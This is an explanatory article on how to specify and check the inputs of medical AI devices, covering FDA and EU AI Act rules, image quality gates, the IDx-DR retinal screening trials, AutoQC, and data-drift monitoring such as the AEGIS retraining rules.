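A developer who wants its device to accept more inputs usually has to submit a new application to FDA. Apple did this in June 2020 for the second version of its watch app, which FDA cleared four months later, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. Alternatively, the developer can include a predetermined change control plan in the original application, describing the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and an assessment of the risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the developer can later make those changes without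 a new application.

For the nodule program, a plan could state that the developer will add a scanner to the specification once the program has been tested on 400 nodules from that scanner and the lower end of the interval is at least 85%. Scanner B would then need at least 380 more nodules. The plan can't change the program's purpose, for example from detecting nodules to detecting blood clots.

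FDA's rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, which depends partly on the kind of input it uses. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements from the body. FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, treats repeated or sequential measurements as a pattern. A program that analyses an ECG or a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is therefore a device. A program that uses a single blood-sugar result from the record may be exempt if it meets the other conditions, such as letting the doctor check the reasons for its advice.

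The D-dimer algorithm could also fall under the exemption, because it reads a finished result from the record. FDA would then not review its input specification, and a mistake over units could do as much harm as in a regulated device.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives both developers and hospitals duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

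Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to supply instructions that state how accurate and robust the system was in testing and which foreseeable circumstances could lower its performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires a hospital to follow the instructions and, if it controls the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

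In the D-dimer example, the developer would be responsible for stating the unit. The hospital controls its own laboratory, so it would be responsible for checking that the new kit reports results in that unit. If the developer had written only "ng/mL", the hospital could follow the instructions exactly and still miss the clots.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

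### Vague law and missing standards

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting no measures or thresholds for robustness. Developers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but the Act doesn't specify how to prove that they have. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. If a developer follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, the system is presumed to comply with the Act.

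The standards are late. The European standards bodies should have delivered them by 30 April 2025, and in November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues expected them in early 2026. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks was also incomplete:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Adopted in Europe as a technical report |
| 2 | Mathematical proofs of robustness | Not yet adopted in Europe in November 2025 |
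| 3 | Statistical tests, including for attacks and distribution shift | Draft international standard |

Part 1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No clinical algorithm can do this, since enough noise will make any detector fail. The series covers only neural networks, so it would be little help to a developer who uses decision trees.

People who defend vague wording usually argue that the right test depends on the context, so no single threshold could suit both a heart monitor and a program that reads letters. Tamponi and colleagues agree that context matters, and conclude that each field needs more detailed standards alongside the general ones. They also propose a public collection of test methods that developers could add to as technology changes.

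As evidence, they compare two studies of neural networks that read medical images. One study used tissue slides to detect kidney cancer and tested six kinds of attack. The other used chest X-rays to detect signs of tuberculosis, and trained its network on Chinese patients and tested it on American ones. The comparison shows that the researchers chose different tests, but not that the networks needed different ones. Both networks also had to handle data from a new source, because the kidney researchers trained theirs on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen.

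The law can't fix one threshold for all devices because they are used in different contexts, but that doesn't justify leaving the form of a robustness claim open. Lawmakers or standards bodies could require every developer to state the changes tested, the performance measure, the tolerated loss and the baseline, and let each field choose the values. An input specification would then show which changes the claim has to cover. For example, if it allows slices 1 to 2 mm thick, the developer would have to report results for both ends of that range.

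### Narrow or broad

A narrow specification prevents an algorithm from being used on inputs it handles badly, but it also excludes some patients. Whether a narrow specification is better than a broad one depends on what happens to those patients without the algorithm.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 700 of them meet a narrow specification. The algorithm finds 95% of these 700 cases and 80% of the other 300. With a broad specification it finds 665 + 240, or 905 cases. With the narrow one it finds 665, and the total depends on who examines the remaining 300:

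| Care for the 300 excluded patients | Cases found among them | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist who finds 90% | 270 | 935 |
| General doctor who finds 70% | 210 | 875 |
| Nobody | 0 | 665 |

The narrow specification finds more cases only if the alternative finds more than 80% of the cases it excludes. A hospital with specialists on duty might therefore reasonably choose a narrower specification than a clinic without any. A full comparison would also count false alarms.

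This calculation requires the 80% figure, and the equivalent figure is unknown for patients on whom nobody has tested the algorithm. That is a good reason to exclude them at first, but the exclusion can last for years if nobody is required to do the missing test. The watch app's age limit was the same in 2020 as in 2018.

Developers also have an incentive to set narrow limits, because leaving out difficult patients raises the published accuracy. Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to state what share of the intended patients each specification excludes, and whether each exclusion is due to a failed test or a lack of testing. A developer could then start with a narrow specification and widen it through a change control plan as results come in. Rare groups would still be at a disadvantage, because collecting 400 nodules from children takes far longer than collecting 400 from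 adults.

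## Checking each input before the algorithm answers

An input specification protects patients only if a person or software checks each input against it. Software can do much of this checking with a quality gate, which rejects unsuitable inputs before the algorithm answers. A gate can examine the file's format and description, the signal quality, the input's similarity to the development data, or the algorithm's uncertainty.

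### Format and signal quality

Hospitals usually store medical images as DICOM files, which have headers that list details such as the scanner's model and the slice thickness. If a program accepts only CT slices 1 to 2 mm thick, software can read the thickness from the header and reject a scan marked 5 mm.

This check is fast, but it is only as reliable as the header. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) examined the series description in the headers of 22,274 images. The description gave the direction of view for only 12,580 (56.5%), and in 364 of those (2.9%) it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

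A check of signal quality measures the image itself. One test of sharpness adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A sharp edge with pixel values of 10, 10, 200 and 200 scores 190², or 36,100. If blur spreads the same edge over 10, 73, 137 and 200, the score falls to 12,034. The developer can set the cutoff at the level of blur where the algorithm starts to fail. Noise also increases the differences between neighbours, so a blurred image with enough noise can pass, and the check needs a separate test for noise.

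### Similarity and uncertainty

A sharp image with a correct header may still be unlike anything the developers tested. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution input. To look for one, software can use the features that a neural network calculates from each image, a list of numbers z. The developer works out the average μ of these features over the development images and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is then

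d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also depends on how unusual their combination is. Suppose the features are heart width and chest width, with a correlation of 0.9. In a large patient, both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the distance is 1.5. In another patient, the heart is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the chest 1.5 below, and the distance is 6.7. If the features follow a bell curve, 99% of the development images have a distance below about 3. A gate with that cutoff would accept the first patient and reject the second, whose heart is large for the chest and who may well be ill.

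The last check withholds an answer when the model is uncertain, for example when its highest probability is below 90%. Conformal prediction can also be used for this, since a set with two diagnoses shows that the model hasn't ruled out either one. But a model can be very confident about an input unlike its training data. For example, a detector might add up weighted pixel values to get a score s and convert it into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An ordinary image with a score of 2 gets a probability of 88%, which is below the 90% threshold, so the detector withholds its answer. If a faulty scanner triples every pixel value, the score rises to 6 and the probability to 99.8%, so the detector answers.

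For a program that reads frontal chest X-rays, the checks can disagree like this:

| Input | Format | Signal quality | Similarity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view with "frontal" in the header | Passes | Passes | Should fail | May pass |
| Badly blurred frontal view | Passes | Fails | May fail | May fail |
| Clear frontal view from an unlisted machine | Fails | Passes | May pass | May pass |
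| Clear frontal view with a doubtful shadow | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### The retinal screening trial of 2018

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause, shows how a gate affects a medical service. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The program IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office, so no eye specialist has to interpret them. The FDA authorised it after the trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff led the company that makes IDx-DR.

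The operator takes four photographs. Within seconds, a separate quality program reports whether they show the right parts of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts the software recommends drops that widen the pupils.

In the trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for retinopathy that was more than mild, and it could grade 96.1% of patients. The three figures leave out different people:

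| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| Also had a full grading by experts, for comparison | 852 |
| Also got a result from IDx-DR | 819 |

The 96.1% is 819 out of 852 people, and those 819 are 92% of everyone who completed the procedures. Abràmoff and colleagues report that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people without an expert grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%.

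The gate rejected the other 33, of whom ten had the disease. Sensitivity and specificity for all 852 patients therefore depend on what a clinic does with those 33. The raw counts, which differ slightly from the published estimates because a statistical model adjusted those, give:

| Patients whom the gate rejected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
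| All see an eye doctor | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| All go home unexamined | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

The differences are small because the gate rejected so few people.

### When the gate rejects one patient in five

Suppose 1,000 healthy people come for screening. The gate rejects 20% of them, and the clinic refers those 200 to a specialist. The algorithm's specificity on accepted images is 90%, so it clears 720 of the remaining 800 people and wrongly refers 80. In total, 280 healthy people get a referral, and overall specificity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

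Google's retinal screening program rejected images at a similar rate in clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics. The program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't take time off work.

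Missed appointments can cancel the benefit of rejecting poor images and referring those patients to a specialist. Suppose the algorithm would have detected disease in 60% of the ill patients whose images were rejected. More disease is then found only if over 60% of those ill patients see a specialist. Where patients would have to travel far, a developer might do better to have the algorithm read mediocre images and mark the results as less reliable.

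A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, counted ungradable images as a reason for referral. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. This total is more useful to a clinic planning appointments than the accuracy on accepted images, although it excludes people whom staff could not photograph at all.

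The most recent figures come from a German diabetes hospital that used IDx-DR on 875 inpatients in 2020 and 2021. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff could not obtain images from 92 patients (10.5%) and that the input check rejected the images of another 228 (26.1%). Only 555 patients (63.4%) got a result.

Procedure probably explains much of the gap between 63.4% and the 96.1% of the 2018 trial. The German staff used no eye drops and could not retake rejected images, because Hunfeld and colleagues wanted to imitate a busy clinic. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, almost the same share as in Germany. Retakes helped many of the others, and 23.6% of participants needed drops. A hospital that buys the program expecting 96.1% therefore has to allow time for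 retakes and drops.

The camera operator's training also affects how many images are rejected. IDx-DR rejected 46.9% of patients' images on a medical student's first day with the camera and none on the fourth day. After a 196-day break, it rejected 18.8%.

A more lenient input check would have helped few of the German patients. Eye doctors could grade only about 5% of the available photographs that IDx-DR had rejected, which would be roughly 40 of the 228 patients. They also could not read 2.8% of the images that IDx-DR had accepted.

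An image can also pass every check without showing the disease. In 26 of the German patients, IDx-DR gave a milder diagnosis than the doctor who examined the eye directly. Doctors who graded the photographs also gave a milder diagnosis in 88.5% of these cases, so some of the damage probably lay outside the photographs.

### Rejected patients are often sicker

Illness can make an input harder to read. A cataract clouds the lens of the eye, which makes retinal photographs hazy, and cataracts are more common in older patients, many of whom have had diabetes for years. A tremor, which can come from Parkinson's disease or low blood sugar, adds muscle noise to an ECG.

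In Germany, patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, those whose images were rejected were 61, and those without images were 64. IDx-DR rejected the images of 61% of the 18 patients with a cataract that blocked the view of the right eye. Staff did not get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. Hunfeld and colleagues picked the highest percentages from 141 possible factors, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower, but the pattern is consistent with the effects of a clouded lens or a damaged retina.

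Results from the American trial suggest the same. Among the 73 people whom the researchers could not fully analyse, 47.9% had a cloudy or ungradable lens, compared with 10.4% of the others. Black participants made up 46.6% of the 73 and 28.2% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues state that race did not differ significantly between the groups, but a direct comparison of those two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. Most of the 73 lacked an expert grading and had not been rejected by IDx-DR, so its input check may reject Black participants and others at similar rates.

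Ten of the 33 patients whom IDx-DR rejected had the disease (30%), compared with 24% of those who received a result. Abràmoff and colleagues call these shares comparable. But with 33 patients, the true share could be from 16% to 49%, so it's unclear from the trial whether the rejected patients were more likely to have the disease.

Developers should therefore report results for every patient who came for the test. They should state how many people came, how many gave a usable image, how many the gate rejected and how many of those rejected had the disease. They should calculate sensitivity and specificity according to what the clinic will do with the rejected patients, as in the table for the 2018 trial.

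A cruder method is to count each missing result as a mistake. When Hunfeld and colleagues did this in comparing IDx-DR's grades with the eye examination, exact agreement fell from 54.2% to 34.2%. The lower figure fairly describes how often the program gave the right grade. It overstates the harm, though, because a patient who gets no result and sees an eye doctor has lost time but has not received a wrong diagnosis.

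### Chest X-rays from 39 centres

A program that checks chest X-rays before they reach the algorithm has to handle images from many kinds of machine. Selby and colleagues built and tested AutoQC, a set of programs that check and standardise these images, with data from 39 centres in seven countries. They used collections from the United Kingdom and Spain for development and three others for testing. They kept one image per patient, which left 21,862 images.

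AutoQC's quality score detected only 34.0% of the poor images, while it correctly passed 96.7% of the good ones. Most of the poor images it missed had scratches or dead pixels, which were common in one of the test collections. Without those images, sensitivity was 100%, and the score detected blur, low contrast, excessive sharpness and large empty borders. The score can therefore detect the faults it measures but almost no others, so the 34.0% figure is more relevant to a hospital whose machines scratch its images.

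A checking program can also learn a shortcut. Selby and colleagues trained networks to tell frontal from side X-rays, partly because file headers are unreliable. A network trained on the original images did significantly worse on images without the writing that technicians add, so it had been relying on the writing as well as the anatomy. Networks trained on images without the writing did well whether or not it was present.

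Cleaning an image carries a small risk of altering the anatomy it shows. AutoQC removes writing by filling in the area with plausible pixels. In 0.47% of the test images, or about five in 1,000, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for writing and filled in parts of the lungs.

Selby and colleagues made AutoQC to prepare research data, and they suggest that radiologists review the images it flags. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 processors. They have not yet tested whether running it before a diagnostic program helps patients.

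### Why no detector recognises every unfamiliar input

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a program is meant for adults, the patient's age is missing, and a gate has only the width of the chest to go by. In this invented example, adults average 30 cm and teenagers 26 cm, both with a standard deviation of 2 cm:

| Gate accepts chests wider than | Adults accepted | Teenagers accepted |
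|---|---|---|
| 26 cm | 98% | 50% |
| 28 cm | 84% | 16% |
| 30 cm | 50% | 2% |

Both adults and teenagers can have a chest of 27 cm, so any cutoff will misclassify some people. Adding measurements such as bone shape would separate the groups better, but the errors would disappear only if no adult had the same measurements as a teenager.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that the problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The developer has examples of familiar inputs but usually none of unfamiliar ones. Any useful gate must accept images from new patients that differ slightly from the examples, but the examples can't rule out that a disease nobody has seen yet will produce images that differ just as slightly.

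These results concern all conceivable inputs. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several such impossibility theorems and notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. If unfamiliar inputs are known to lie far from familiar ones, as a photograph of a cat does from an X-ray, a distance check can work well. A developer can test the gate by collecting side views, X-rays of hands and images from other machines, and measuring how many of each it rejects. The result holds for the kinds of input collected.

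A neural network trained to find pneumonia keeps the features that help it do so and may discard the rest. If a rare tumour leaves those features unchanged, the image's Mahalanobis distance is as small as a healthy lung's, even if the image looks very odd to a radiologist.

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a policy paper from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes a voluntary check of this kind. Before using a device, the doctor would learn whether the patient's image is an outlier relative to the images used to develop it. If so, the doctor could do without the device, have its answer confirmed in another way, or use the answer with less confidence. Coleman argues that this protects people whom demographic statistics miss, since a patient from a well-represented group can still have unusual anatomy. That is a good reason to check individual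 images, but a doctor can't work out from an image's distance to the development images how much less confidence to have. A small distance could also falsely reassure the doctor if the features used to measure it don't capture the patient's kind of tumour.

### Alarms on the stream of inputs

Hospitals can also detect drift, a gradual or sudden change in the inputs, by comparing recent inputs as a group with those from an earlier period. For example, a few dozen images can show that a laboratory has changed its stain when a single image may not.

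A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For one feature, such as the patient's age, it calculates

D = largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all x,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of earlier and recent patients with a value of at most x. If 40% of the earlier patients were 60 or younger and 65% of the recent ones are, the gap at 60 is 0.25, and D is at least that large. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone produces a D above 0.19 about 5% of the time. With 10,000 in each, the limit is 0.019, so a large hospital will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

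Watching many features at once also produces false alarms. With 34 independent features and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 34.

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the algorithm may be as accurate as before, or more accurate if the new patients are easier to diagnose. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on chest X-rays, including some taken when COVID-19 appeared. The algorithm's performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, and detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

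The title of *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, names the distinctions a hospital has to make after an alarm. Software can detect new metal markers on X-rays, but the markers are irrelevant to the diagnosis. A higher share of elderly patients is relevant but may not make the algorithm less accurate. To find out whether it does, staff have to label some recent cases and measure the algorithm's accuracy on them.

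*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), which presents a monitoring system called MMC+, notes that hospitals with a known and documented drift are hard to find, so researchers have few real cases on which to test alarms. It also warns against monitoring radiologists' reports instead of the images, because a new radiologist or report template changes the reports while the images stay the same.

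### AEGIS and its decisions

Somebody also has to decide what follows from an alarm. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose fixed rules for hospitals or companies that retrain a model as new data arrive, for example under a change control plan. After each retraining, AEGIS tests the new model on the same held-out cases and issues one of four decisions. It works down a list and stops at the first rule that applies. In a trial with a model that predicts sepsis, the rules were roughly these:

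| Decision on the new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or a clear fall from the first model's results |
| Conditional approval | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm for the model already in use can sound when the drift score exceeds 0.90. This score appears to be the share of the 34 monitored features that have changed significantly, since the reported scores of 0.412 and 0.029 match 14/34 and 1/34.

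The separate alarm is the most useful part of the design. In the last of ten retrainings, the researchers fed in 25,000 records with corrupted labels and readings. The new model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, so AEGIS rejected it, and the alarm sounded for the old model because it failed on the same records. A hospital in that position has no safe model and must go back to working without one. The new model's AUC had only fallen from 0.922 at the start to 0.912, so a rule based on AUC would have detected little change.

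When the researchers added patients from a second hospital in the sixth retraining, the drift score rose to 0.412 and the AUC stayed at 0.922. The AUC comes from the fixed held-out cases, so it doesn't show whether the model was less accurate on the second hospital's patients.

AEGIS's approval rules also need work. AEGIS sent the seventh model to clinical review because its sensitivity, 0.702, was 0.021 below the first model's, and the tolerance was 0.015. It approved the eighth model, whose sensitivity was even lower at 0.697, though the stated tolerance called for review. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative, and a hospital would want a higher minimum sensitivity than 0.65, which allows a model to miss a third of sepsis cases.

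The first five retrainings used ordinary data from one hospital, and the researchers set up the other five to trigger particular decisions, so the trial tests the rules but provides little evidence about real drift. A second experiment compared unaltered batches of patients from the two hospitals. The drift score separated the hospitals with an AUC of 0.82 when each batch had 25 patients, and the separation was perfect with 100 or more. At the cutoff of 0.30, AEGIS needed batches of about 500 to detect every change of hospital. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital, but the true rate could still be 3%, or even higher because the batches drew on the same pool of patients. A small clinic that sees 500 such patients a year would wait a year for a reliable alarm.

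AEGIS compares only inputs. If the hospital adopted a new definition of sepsis, patients' readings would look the same and the drift score would stay near zero, but more of the model's answers would be wrong. Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual decline is not a reportable event, so it would not appear in FDA's database of adverse events either. To detect it, the hospital would have to keep labelling a sample of new cases under the current definition, even in months without an alarm.
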